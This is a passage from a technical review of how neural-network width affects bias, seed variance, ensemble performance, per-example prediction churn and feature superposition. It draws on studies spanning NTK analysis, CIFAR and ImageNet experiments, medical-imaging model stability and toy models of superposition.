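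The model's features never change, unlike those of real networks. To compare the model with real networks, the researchers trained ResNets to separate living things from objects in CIFAR-5m. Networks with frozen features followed the predicted curve closely. Networks that learned features improved much faster with extra computation, so the model explains how task-dependent exponents can arise but not their values in ordinary networks.

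### Why some parts of the target take longer

Vyas and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in the neural tangent kernel (NTK). In the lazy regime, where this kernel stays fixed, it splits the learning problem into independent patterns over the inputs, called eigenfunctions or modes. Each mode has an eigenvalue λ that sets how quickly the network learns it. If $c_k$ is the share of the target that lies along mode k, the loss after time t is

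$$L(t)=\sum_k c_k\,e^{-2\lambda_k t}$$

Width could therefore affect the loss by changing the eigenvalues, and so the speed at which the network learns each mode. It could also change the modes themselves, so that more of the target lies in modes the network learns slowly.

The researchers trained three-layer networks in the lazy regime to learn a quadratic function of five-dimensional inputs, with fresh data at every step. Wider networks reached lower loss, even when outputs were averaged over seeds. The loss of the averaged networks closely matched the loss predicted from the averaged kernel, so averaging the outputs did not remove the error caused by the kernel. The kernel's eigenvalues hardly changed with width, but in narrow networks a larger share of the target lay on the modes that are learned slowly.

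As an example, take a fast mode with λ = 1 and a slow one with λ = 0.1. A wide network has 90% of the target on the fast mode, and a narrow one has 70%. At time 2 the wide network's loss is

$$0.9\,e^{-4}+0.1\,e^{-0.4}\approx 0.084$$

and the narrow network's is $0.7\,e^{-4}+0.3\,e^{-0.4}\approx 0.214$.

| Time | Wide (90/10) | Narrow (70/30) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
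| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.041 | 3.0 |

The two networks' losses are almost equal at first because neither has learned much. Later, both have learned the fast mode, but the narrow network has three times as much left to learn. Its relative disadvantage persists even though both networks learn each mode at the same speed.

Lazy networks don't learn features, and Vyas and colleagues found that feature learning can reduce the effect. They therefore repeated the analysis on the ResNets they had trained on CIFAR-5m. They computed each network's NTK at the end of training, averaged it over seeds, and calculated how quickly a learner using that kernel from the start would fit the labels. Kernels from wider networks gave slightly faster learning. Again, the eigenvalues were nearly the same at every width, but the share of the target on slow modes differed.

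This extends the pattern to realistic networks, but it does not prove that slow modes caused the gap in their training. The calculation uses the kernel from the end of training, although the kernel changed throughout, and it uses squared error instead of cross-entropy. CIFAR-5m is also the task on which narrow networks lost the least performance. The researchers did not run the same analysis on ImageNet or text, where the bias was larger. They also did not derive why a narrower layer should move the target towards slow modes, or how this would produce the exponents they measured.

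### Whether an improvement carries over to new data

A narrow network might also fall behind because small samples of data give it a less reliable direction in which to improve. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in networks enlarged by inserting a new block. Each example has a gradient at the insertion point, a list of numbers for how changing each hidden activation would change the loss. Zhang, Liu and colleagues average the gradients over M training examples and over K test examples. If the dot product of the two averages is zero or negative, the direction that helps on the training sample does not help on the test sample.

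They bound the probability of this failure by

$$\frac{1}{1+n\,d},\qquad n=\frac{MK}{M+K+1},\qquad d=\min\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|^4}{\mu^\top\Sigma\,\mu},\ \frac{\|\mu\|^4}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}\right)$$

where μ is the average gradient over all data and Σ is the covariance of the individual gradients, a measure of how they scatter around the average. The quantity d, which they call the effective alignment dimension, is large when examples mostly agree on how the activations should change.

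Zhang and colleagues trained 32-layer language models at six widths from 512 to 3,072, with eight seeds each and the same amount of text. Across four text collections, d rose from about 3–4 at the smallest widths to about 9–10 at the largest. With one 2,048-token sequence per sample, the measured failure rate fell from 28.5% to 22.7%. The theoretical ceiling is 46% for d = 3.5 and 24% for d = 9.5. In convolutional networks and the Pythia language models, d also rose with width.

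This advantage may matter little in ordinary training. With eight sequences per sample, the failure rate was 0.7% at the smallest width, and with more than 16 it was close to zero at almost every width. The study measured gradients only in finished models, so it did not track how the gap developed during training, and it did not compare ensembles. Its theory does not guarantee that widening helps, because the bound improves only if d rises.

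### Repeated data and wrong labels

The results so far mostly concern online training. When a network sees the same examples many times, training loss and test loss diverge, and width affects them differently.

Vyas and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m. As width grew, both the bias and the variance shrank towards zero on the test images, but neither did on the training images, even at the largest widths. The networks had nearly memorized the training set by then, so the researchers compared losses on a logarithmic scale, where 0.001 and 0.0001 are as far apart as 1 and 0.1. Networks with such gaps in training loss can still give almost identical answers on new images.

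The scaling model of Bordelon and colleagues shows how both results can be true. Once a learner has more random features than training examples, its training loss falls exponentially at a rate that depends on its size, so the training losses of learners of different sizes keep moving apart on a logarithmic scale. Their test losses all level off because the training data is limited.

In a harder test, Vyas and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 images with half of the labels made noisy. Test loss fell, rose and fell again during training, a pattern called double descent. Results varied much more between random seeds than with clean labels, and single networks of different widths differed clearly on the test images. Some ensembles of narrow networks outperformed ensembles of wider ones. The researchers suspect this reversal can happen only when networks see the same training data more than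 once.

One likely reason is that wider networks learn faster, which includes memorizing wrong labels when data is repeated. Averaging over seeds would not remove errors that all the wide networks had learned from the same labels. Bordelon and colleagues saw a similar reversal on text. Wider transformers always did better on 100 million tokens of Wikitext before any repetition, but larger ones could overfit and do worse when trained repeatedly on a sample of 5 million tokens.

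Networks of different widths can keep behaving alike for a while after the training data starts to repeat. ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, behaved consistently across widths on ImageNet for about five passes through the data, or 40,000 steps. The training losses at different widths then separated sharply as the network began to overfit.

### When seed variance is the larger part

In some experiments, much of a narrow network's error comes from variance rather than bias. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* trained small ReLU networks to fit polynomials from a fixed dataset, using 20 datasets and 20 seeds (400 networks) for each setting. With few training examples, a finite network did about as well as the infinitely wide lazy network, and sometimes better if it learned features. With more examples it fell behind, and averaging the predictions of 20 networks removed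 much of its error.

They located the point where seed variance makes up half of the test error. For these polynomials, the infinitely wide network's error falls as 1/P² with P training examples, while seed variance is proportional to 1/N for a network of width N. The two are comparable when P is about √N, or about 32 examples for a network of width 1,000. On harder tasks, error falls more slowly with data, so this point comes later. If the error fell as $P^{-0.5}$, it would come at about N² examples, or a million for the same network. Stronger feature learning also delayed it.

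These networks trained until they fitted every example, so each had time to learn the slow modes learnable from its data. A network that sees each example once may stop training long before it learns those modes. This difference probably explains why seed variance mattered most in the polynomial study and bias mattered most in the online runs, though no experiment has varied only the training time.

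The polynomial study also suggests that some bias comes from random variation in the kernel. For lazy networks, averaging the kernels and then fitting the data once gave a lower error than fitting each network to the data and averaging their predictions. This agrees with the theory, in which random variation in the kernel shifts the average output. When the networks learned features strongly, the difference was negligible.

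### Four small networks that matched one larger network

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest case of an ensemble matching a larger network. It compares an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one larger network, a WideResNet-18-4, on CIFAR-10. The comparison uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. The ensemble and the single network both scored 0.084. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way as the original, both scored 0.210.

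Abe and colleagues then asked whether the ensemble and the larger network gained on the same images. For each image, they measured how much each improved on a single ResNet-18. The correlation between the gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. An ensemble of VGG-11 networks gave similar results against the same larger network.

An ensemble's gain in Brier score on an image equals the variance of its members' probabilities, summed over the classes. Suppose there are two classes and four networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Their scores average 0.42, while their averaged prediction of 0.7 scores 0.18, so the gain is 0.24. If all four had given 0.7, the gain would be zero. The high correlation therefore means that larger networks improve most on images where small networks with different seeds disagree.

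The ensemble's gains and the larger network's gains have a correlation of 0.81, but the two models can still give different answers. Both gains are measured against the same ResNet-18, so both models have room to improve on images where the ResNet-18 did badly. Abe and colleagues allowed for this with control comparisons, and found that the ensemble and the larger network were about as similar in their gains as two ensembles, or two single networks, with matching performance.

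This seems to conflict with the finding that narrow ensembles cannot match a wide network, but the studies asked different questions. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble with a larger network of equal performance, whereas Vyas and colleagues compared ensembles with much wider networks too. Suppose again that bias b and variance v both fall as 1/N. An ensemble of E networks of width N then performs as well as a single network of width

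$$N'=N\,\frac{b+v}{b+v/E}$$

If the variance is three times the bias, an ensemble of four networks performs as well as a single network 2.3 times as wide. If the variance is a quarter of the bias, the ensemble only matches a network 1.2 times as wide. In both cases, a sufficiently wide network outperforms the ensemble.

The conditions in Abe and colleagues' experiments also favoured the ensemble. Vyas and colleagues found little bias on CIFAR-5m, which is similar to CIFAR-10, and much more on ImageNet and text. Abe and colleagues trained on the same 50,000 images many times, while the main results on bias came from online training. Abe and colleagues also used conventional ResNets rather than a controlled set of widths under μP, and the ResNet and WideResNet designs may differ in more than width. They averaged the networks' probabilities, while Vyas and colleagues averaged logits. No study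 has changed these conditions one at a time.

### Why more disagreement does not help large networks

If ensembles gain from the disagreement among their members, engineers could try to increase it. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on 574 ensembles. They split an ensemble's loss into two parts:

$$\text{ensemble loss}=\text{average loss of its members}-\text{diversity}$$

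Diversity here is how much averaging the members' predictions reduces the loss, and it is zero only if all members make the same predictions. Four training methods directly rewarded or penalized diversity.

Rewarding diversity during training improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks, such as ResNet-8, but made 61% of the ensembles of larger networks worse. In ensembles of three ResNet-18s on ImageNet, the strongest reward lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. Large networks already classify most images correctly and with high confidence. For them to disagree on such an image, at least one network must become less confident in the right answer, which can only make the prediction worse. The training methods could not limit the extra disagreement to images that the ensemble would have got wrong.

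The researchers also varied the width of ResNets. Ensembles improved steadily as their members grew wider, but diversity among the members first rose and then fell. They found the same pattern in simple classifiers built on random features, where diversity peaked at about the size at which a classifier could first fit all its training data. Seed variance therefore does not fall as 1/N at every width. Beyond the peak, wider members disagreed less, but the ensembles kept improving because each member was better on its own.

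## Which individual examples change their prediction with width

Studies that track individual inputs across many training runs show which predictions change when a wide network replaces a narrow one, which average loss doesn't show.

### Changes between seeds and changes between widths

Some of the differences in predictions between a narrow and a wide network would also occur between two narrow networks trained with different seeds. The rest arise because wide networks, as a group, tend to predict a different answer than narrow ones do.

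For one input, let $p_k$ be the share of narrow networks that answer class k, and $q_k$ the share of wide networks that do. Two narrow networks with different seeds disagree with probability $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, and two wide ones with probability $1-\sum_k q_k^2$. The probability that a narrow and a wide network disagree splits exactly into two parts:

$$1-\sum_k p_kq_k=\underbrace{\tfrac12\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)+\tfrac12\Big(1-\sum_k q_k^2\Big)}_{\text{effect of seeds}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{effect of width}}$$

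Suppose 70% of narrow networks correctly call a photograph a cat and 30% call it a fox, while wide networks split 90 to 10. Two narrow networks then disagree 42% of the time, and two wide networks 18%. A narrow and a wide network disagree 34% of the time, but 30 of those points (the average of 42 and 18) come from random seeds and only 4 from width. Disagreement between two networks, called churn, is therefore a poor way to detect an effect of width. Per-example accuracy, the share of networks that get an input right, shows the shift from 70% to 90%, but measuring it takes many networks.

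Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. Average accuracy was 94.42%. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. Both were classified correctly by 21.83% of the networks, almost exactly the 21.97% expected if the two outcomes were independent. Only five pairs of images in the test set differed from the rate expected under independence by more than two percentage points. Whether a new seed leads to a correct prediction on one image is therefore nearly independent of whether it does so on another.

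Over a large test set, the random seed mostly changes which images a fully trained network gets wrong and has little effect on the total number of errors. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and picked the quarter of networks that did best on one half. On the other half, those networks beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points.

### Images that gain and lose from extra width

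Nguyen and colleagues compared per-example accuracy on CIFAR-10 across ResNets of several widths. Accuracy rose with width on many images, most of all on those that small networks often, but not always, got right. It fell on some others.

Infinite-width theory suggests one reason why some images get worse. Take the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival, and suppose that widening leaves the average margin unchanged but reduces the standard deviation between seeds from 0.40 at width 128 to 0.10 at width 2048, as in the earlier example. If margins follow a bell curve, the share of networks that answer correctly changes as follows:

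| Average margin | Correct at width 128 | Correct at width 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.30 | 77% | 99.9% |
| +0.10 | 60% | 84% |
| −0.10 | 40% | 16% |
| −0.30 | 23% | 0.1% |

With less variance across seeds, the networks agree more often, whether their usual answer is right or wrong. Wide networks are therefore less likely than narrow ones to get an image right by chance when the usual answer is wrong. In practice the average margin also changes with width, and since overall accuracy rises, it must improve on enough images to outweigh these losses. This explanation is only tentative for these ResNets, because they did not use the μP scaling that the theory assumes.

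Width and depth also affect different images, as the earlier comparison of 62-layer networks with equally accurate 14-layer networks of double width showed. Nguyen and colleagues made a similar comparison on ImageNet. Starting from a 50-layer ResNet, they either made the third of its four stages 2.8 times as wide or added blocks to that stage until the network had 83 layers. Both designs reached about 78% accuracy.

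The accuracy of the two designs differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes, where chance alone would produce about 50. The differences were small:

| Group of classes | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 68 classes of structures and geological formations | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| 62 classes of consumer goods | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| 118 breeds of dog | 81.6% | 81.6% |

Seashores, libraries and bookshops were among the five classes that most favoured width. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so the advantage on structures and geological formations amounts to about ten images out of 3,400. The researchers computed these figures on different networks from those they used to pick the categories, which guards against choosing categories that differed by luck. Class membership explained only 11% of the difference between the designs on individual images, so most of the difference was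 between images of the same class.

A comparison that changed only width gave less clear results. In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) asked why networks of very different widths can lose a similar share of their weights before accuracy drops. To test one possible explanation, that wide networks compute different functions, they listed which validation images each network got right and used t-SNE, which places similar lists close together on a flat map.

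On MNIST, fully connected networks with five times the standard width formed a cluster, while the narrowest ones, at a tenth of the standard width, differed greatly from one another. All of these networks trained to the same loss, so better average performance cannot easily explain the clustering. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks of three widths showed no clear pattern. These comparisons use t-SNE maps, which preserve neighbourhoods better than distances, so they can't show how many answers changed. Schoots and colleagues concluded that the question needs more investigation.

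### Why more accurate networks usually give steadier answers

The churn between two networks with the same error rate ε can be anything from 0 to 2ε, and for real networks it is often near the middle of this range. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same data from different seeds and found that the networks in each pair disagreed on nearly as many test images as each got wrong. They call this the generalization disagreement equality.

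The two spam filters that each get 90 of 100 emails right would disagree on 18 emails on average if their mistakes were independent. The equality predicts 10 disagreements, with each filter making five mistakes of its own and sharing the other five. At 95% accuracy, the two figures are 9.5 and 5. If the equality holds at both widths, a wide network with half the error of a narrow one also has half the churn between seeds.

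The equality follows from calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Here the probability of a class is the share of seeds whose networks predict it. If 70% of networks predict "cat" and 30% predict "dog" on each of 1,000 photographs, calibration means that 700 of the photographs show cats.

1. On the 700 cats, 30% of the networks are wrong, which gives 210 errors per network on average.
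2. On the 300 dogs, 70% are wrong, which gives another 210. The error rate is therefore 42%.
3. Two networks disagree when one votes "cat" and the other "dog", which has probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

In a calibrated group of networks, the true label behaves like the vote of one more network, so networks disagree with the true label as often as with each other. The two rates match for every possible split of the votes, so they also match over a whole test set.

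Churn matches error on average, but not for each image. If all networks misclassify a photograph in the same way, its error is 100% and its churn is zero, so consistent predictions are not necessarily correct.

*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) derives the same result by splitting squared error into bias and variance. If a network's answer is scored as 1 for the class it chooses and 0 for the rest, a wrong label has a squared error of 2, so the error rate is half the average squared error. The seed variance of these scores equals the disagreement rate. When the disagreement rate equals the error rate, seed variance is therefore half of the squared error, and the other half is bias in the usual statistical sense. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the bias of narrow width outweighs seed variance, because that bias is only the shortfall against a much wider network.

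### Where the equality holds

Jiang and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with many variations in width, depth and batch size. When two networks shared their training data, the test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the rate at which their predictions disagreed. This disagreement rate also followed the small changes in error that these design choices caused.

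In one of the harder tests, networks learned CIFAR-10 from only 10,000 images. Networks that differed only in their initial weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates cannot exceed a particular measure of calibration error. Here that measure was 9.8 points, well above the actual gap of 3.0 points.

The results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues fit the equality on CIFAR-10, where the error rate was 8.3% and churn was 8.0%, but not on ImageNet, where churn was well below the error rate. Different seeds often gave the same wrong answer on ImageNet, so their votes agreed more than their accuracy justified.

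Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the equality is less useful than it looks. They show that it follows almost directly from the votes being calibrated, because the disagreement rate is the error rate that the vote shares imply. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the error directly. They also found that calibration gets worse on inputs where networks disagree more, even when the test data resemble the training data, so the equality is least reliable on hard inputs.

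Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture, such as photographs, and tested them on others, such as cartoons or sketches. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the equality roughly held for most pairs of styles, but it failed when networks trained on photographs classified cartoons or sketches, and when those trained on sketches classified photographs.

The equality implies that a wider network's predictions depend less on the seed if the network is more accurate and the votes stay calibrated. It does not determine which images wide and narrow networks will classify differently.

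### Disagreement between seeds at seven widths

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested how width affects seed churn. They trained 14-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 at seven widths, with 100 networks at the standard width and 30 at each of the others. In one set of runs, they varied every source of randomness, including the initial weights, data order, image augmentation and GPU arithmetic. In another, they held all of these constant and changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows.

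| Width relative to standard | Churn, all randomness varied | Churn, one weight changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| 0.25 | 25.9% | 25.2% |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 8 | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Every doubling of the width reduced churn. At the standard width, networks had an error rate of 10.0% and a churn of 10.7%, as the equality predicts. Summers and Dinneen could not tell whether the decline comes from width itself or from wider networks being more accurate. Accuracy may well explain most of it. Nguyen and colleagues trained 14-layer ResNets by a different recipe, and error fell with width as churn does in the table, from 8.0% at the standard width to 5.9%, 4.6% and 4.1% at two, four and eight times that width.

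Churn fell by a factor of 4.2 as width grew sixteenfold, from half the standard width to eight times it. This is also close to the infinite-width estimate of a fourfold drop. The match could be partly a coincidence, because the estimate assumes μP and margins spread evenly around zero.

At every width, a tiny change to one weight caused almost as much churn as all the other randomness combined. In one pair of runs at the standard width, it moved accuracy by more than ten points after three passes through the data, although both networks finished at about 90%. In wide networks, the change altered fewer final predictions, but its effect was just as large relative to the other randomness. Jordan reproduced the one-weight result and found that it depends on how long the networks train.

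Wide networks picked the same top class more often but did not rank the remaining scores more alike. Summers and Dinneen ranked all the scores that each network gave to all classes and images, then correlated the rankings of pairs of networks. The correlation was 0.87 at the standard width and 0.81 at eight times that width, although churn had fallen by almost two thirds. In the matched μP runs, by contrast, the logits of the correct class became more similar as width grew.

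### Larger networks for medical images

Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for the same input. In medicine, it can mean that a patient's diagnosis depends on which random seed a developer used.

Larger networks can draw more intricate boundaries between classes, which leaves more room for two networks to differ. But if larger networks make fewer mistakes, the disagreement equality predicts that they will disagree less.

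Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, a study of 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. They compared EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network with 5.3 million parameters, with EfficientNet-B4, which has 19.5 million. For each design and dataset, they trained 50 networks from the same ImageNet-pretrained weights, varying only the random starting weights of the final layer. A case counts as stable if all 50 networks give it the same diagnosis.

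Their figures for the net change in stable cases, and for the share of cases that changed status, together give the approximate flow in each direction:

| Images | Accuracy, B0 | Accuracy, B4 | Cases that became stable | Cases that became unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| OCT scans of the retina | 86.7% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 2.2% |
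| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | 21.8% | 9.0% |

Accuracy rose by 4.4 points on both OCT scans and breast ultrasound, and the share of stable cases rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points, respectively. On the other datasets, the share changed by less than a point. The share can stay about the same even when results change for individual patients. On chest X-rays, about as many cases became stable as became unstable.

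Even in the breast ultrasound test set, which had the largest net gain in stability, about 14 of the 156 images became unstable, while about 34 became stable. The smaller networks had all diagnosed some of the newly unstable cases correctly and had all got others wrong. For the cases they had all got wrong, the new disagreement is useful because it can alert a doctor to a possible mistake that was previously invisible.

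The study shows the effect of making a network larger, but not of width alone, because its EfficientNets grew in both width and depth. EfficientNets normally grow in input resolution too, but Lockfisch and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels throughout. Their networks also shared most of their starting weights, so the results may not carry over to networks trained from scratch.

Disagreement between models trained with different seeds may help to show in advance which predictions will change when a developer replaces a model. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) found that the inputs on which nearly equally good models disagree often include most of those whose prediction changes after an update with new training data. The paper did not test updates that widen a network, but two other findings are consistent with the same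 pattern. Nguyen and colleagues found that widening helps most on images that small networks get right only some of the time, and the earlier finding was that ensembling and a larger network help on many of the same images.

### Risk estimates when extra capacity does not help

A predicted risk can change a lot without changing a yes-or-no decision, so studies of labels alone miss some of the instability. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how much one person's estimated risk varies across 100 retrainings of a model, using the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

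In a simulation, they generated people whose true risk followed a simple formula with three informative variables and two irrelevant ones. They then trained models on 500 people at a time. For people with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the ranges were:

| Model | New training data each time | Same data, new seed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic training | 26 points | 0 points |
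| Logistic regression, trained on random batches | 24 points | 8 points |
| Network with one hidden layer of 40 units | 39 points | 11 points |
| Network with two hidden layers of 180 units | 49 points | 14 points |

In this simulation, instability from seeds was only about 28% as large as instability from new training data for both neural networks, whereas Miller and Blume describe the two as comparable. The 14-point range across seeds is still wide enough to matter to a patient. Much of that range came from training on random batches, since even logistic regression, with only six parameters here, varied by 8 points when trained that way.

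The larger network gave less stable estimates, unlike the wider ResNets, whose labels became steadier. Accuracy probably explains the difference, since all four models were right about 73% to 74% of the time and the simple formula left the larger networks nothing extra to learn. With 5,000 training examples, the ranges caused by new data shrank to 13 points for the smaller network and 15 for the larger one. The two networks also differ in depth, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of width.

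The researchers found the same contrast between logistic regression and neural networks in data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments, where the models predicted death within 30 days. About 7% of patients died, and the clinical decision threshold was also about 7%. The neural networks' risk estimates varied most for high-risk patients, but most of these patients were so far above the threshold that their classification stayed the same.

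## How many features a layer of a given width can represent

A wide network may answer some inputs differently from a narrow one because its layers can represent features that the narrow one leaves out. In this account, a feature is a property of the input, such as being French text or mentioning a dog, and a layer represents it as a direction in its activation space. A layer of width m has at most m directions at right angles to one another, but language models seem to represent far more features than that. This is possible because each input contains only a few of the features, so overlapping directions rarely interfere with each other. Researchers call this superposition.

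### A toy model of superposition

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the standard toy model in 2022. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a version in which the input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Feature i is active with probability $p_i$, and its strength $x_i$ is then a random number between 0 and 2. Otherwise $x_i$ is zero. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m much smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

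$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\,w_i,\qquad y_i=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot h+b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature i, a list of m numbers, and $b_i$ is a constant that the network learns. The loss adds up the squared differences between the reconstructed strengths $y_i$ and the true ones. If every direction has length 1, the reading for feature i is

$$w_i\cdot h=x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}x_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

The sum at the end is interference from the other active features. It depends on the overlaps $w_i\cdot w_j$, which are zero for directions at right angles.

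A single dimension can represent two features if they point in opposite directions, +1 for A and −1 for B. When only A is active, with strength 1, the layer's value is 1. The reading is then 1 for A and −1 for B, and taking the maximum of each reading and 0 gives the correct strengths, 1 and 0. When both features are active with strength 1, they cancel, and both readings are wrongly 0. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only one input in 10,000.

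With many features, a slightly negative $b_i$ also removes small positive interference, but it lowers the reading when feature $i$ is active.

### Why the squared overlap is about 1/m

The squared overlap (dot product) of two random unit vectors in m dimensions averages 1/m. Rotating the space does not change the overlap, so we can assume the first vector points along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's m coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/m.

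| Width m | Mean squared overlap | Typical overlap | Typical interference from 50 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.00195 | 0.044 | 0.36 |
| 4,096 | 0.00024 | 0.016 | 0.13 |

The last column is √(50 × 4/3 ÷ m), where 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature. The average strength is 1, so interference is serious at width 512 and mild at 4,096.

Training cannot arrange the directions much better than chance does. For n directions of length 1, the mean squared overlap is at least

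$$\frac{n-m}{m\,(n-1)}$$

With 50,000 features, this minimum is only 1% below the random value at width 512 and 8% below it at width 4,096. In a layer of width m, no more than m(m+1)/2 directions can all overlap equally, which is about 131,000 at width 512 and 8.4 million at width 4,096.

### Two ways for the loss to fall with width

Liu and colleagues trained toy models with 10,240 features and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the vectors of rarely used features towards zero, and reversing it pushes every feature's vector towards length 1.

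With strong weight decay, superposition was weak. The network represented roughly the m most frequent features and ignored the rest, so the loss was 4/3 times the total frequency of the ignored features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as $i^{-\alpha}$, with α above 1, the loss falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. For α = 1.2, doubling the width removes only 13% of the loss. The loss levels off in the same way in the scaling model of Bordelon and colleagues, in which a learner combines frozen features. When the frequencies fell exponentially or linearly, the loss did not follow a power law.

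With reversed weight decay, superposition was strong. The network represented every feature, and the remaining loss came from overlaps between features. Under all three frequency patterns, this loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width roughly halved it. At equal width, networks with stronger superposition had lower loss. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the loss fell faster than 1/m only when frequencies were very uneven, with α above about 1.5, but they did not derive this result.

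### The test on open-weight language models

To see whether real models behave like the strong regime, Liu and colleagues examined four families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which turns the last layer's activations into logits. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the loss with a part that shrinks with width and a part that does not:

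$$L=\frac{C}{m^{a}}+L'$$

The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width reduces the first part by about 47%. The inferred exponent for Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models was 0.88 ± 0.06.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) object that a matching exponent does not identify the mechanism. The overlaps come from the output matrix, so they cannot show what limits the loss in the rest of the network. A stronger test would check whether measured interference predicts how altering the width or the feature frequencies changes the loss.

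Larger models in these families are also deeper, so the exponent mixes the effects of width and depth. Liu and Gore, two of the three researchers, later tried to separate them in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026). They propose that the loss is an unavoidable minimum plus three terms, which are inversely proportional to the width, the number of layers and the cube root of training time. The formula fits the Pythia models well, but this is a weak test of the width term because Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and fitted three coefficients to the final losses of only six models. They concede that the Pythia evidence is less conclusive for width and depth than for training time. The Chinchilla models give better support because they cover a wider range of combinations of width and depth.

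Even in toy models, loss does not always fall in inverse proportion to width. In the toy model in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), the final loss scaled as width to the power −1.30 as width grew from 32 to 512.

### From some features to all of them

*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) found that increasing the toy model's width can, by itself, take the network from leaving some features out to representing all of them. The main experiment used 10,000 equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active at a time. In narrow networks, the vectors for some features had a substantial length, while the rest had shrunk almost to zero. As the width grew, the share of represented features rose smoothly until it reached 100% at a critical width.

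The transition comes from a trade-off. Leaving a feature out costs the same at any width, because the reconstruction misses it whenever it is active. Representing it adds interference, which shrinks as the layer widens. With n features and E active at a time, the two costs are comparable at a width of about

$$m^{*}\sim E\,\ln\frac{n}{E}$$

up to a constant factor. For E = 50 and n = 10,000 this gives 50 × ln 200 ≈ 265.

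| | Below the critical width | Above it |
|---|---|---|
| Features represented | Some, but still more than m | All |
| Main source of loss | Missing features | Interference |
| Effect of doubling the width | Small | Loss roughly halves |
| Effect of doubling the active features | Loss roughly doubles | Loss roughly quadruples |

The features in this experiment were all equally frequent, so which ones a narrow network left out must have been random. Two narrow networks with different seeds would then lack different features, which could explain some of the churn between their predictions.

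When some features were more frequent than others, networks represented the rare ones last, which raised the critical width. The loss was still lower, because frequent features took up more of the available dimensions and had less interference.

In the toy model, widening the layer first adds features and later separates the ones already there. Language features vary enormously in frequency, so widening a language model may do both at once, moving common features further apart while still adding rare ones.

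### What narrow language models lose

The cleanest test in language models is Sarkar and Deka's *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), which varied only the width. They trained five "students" to imitate the next-token probabilities of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. Each student also had 24 layers. Four were narrower than Pythia-410M and one was equally wide.

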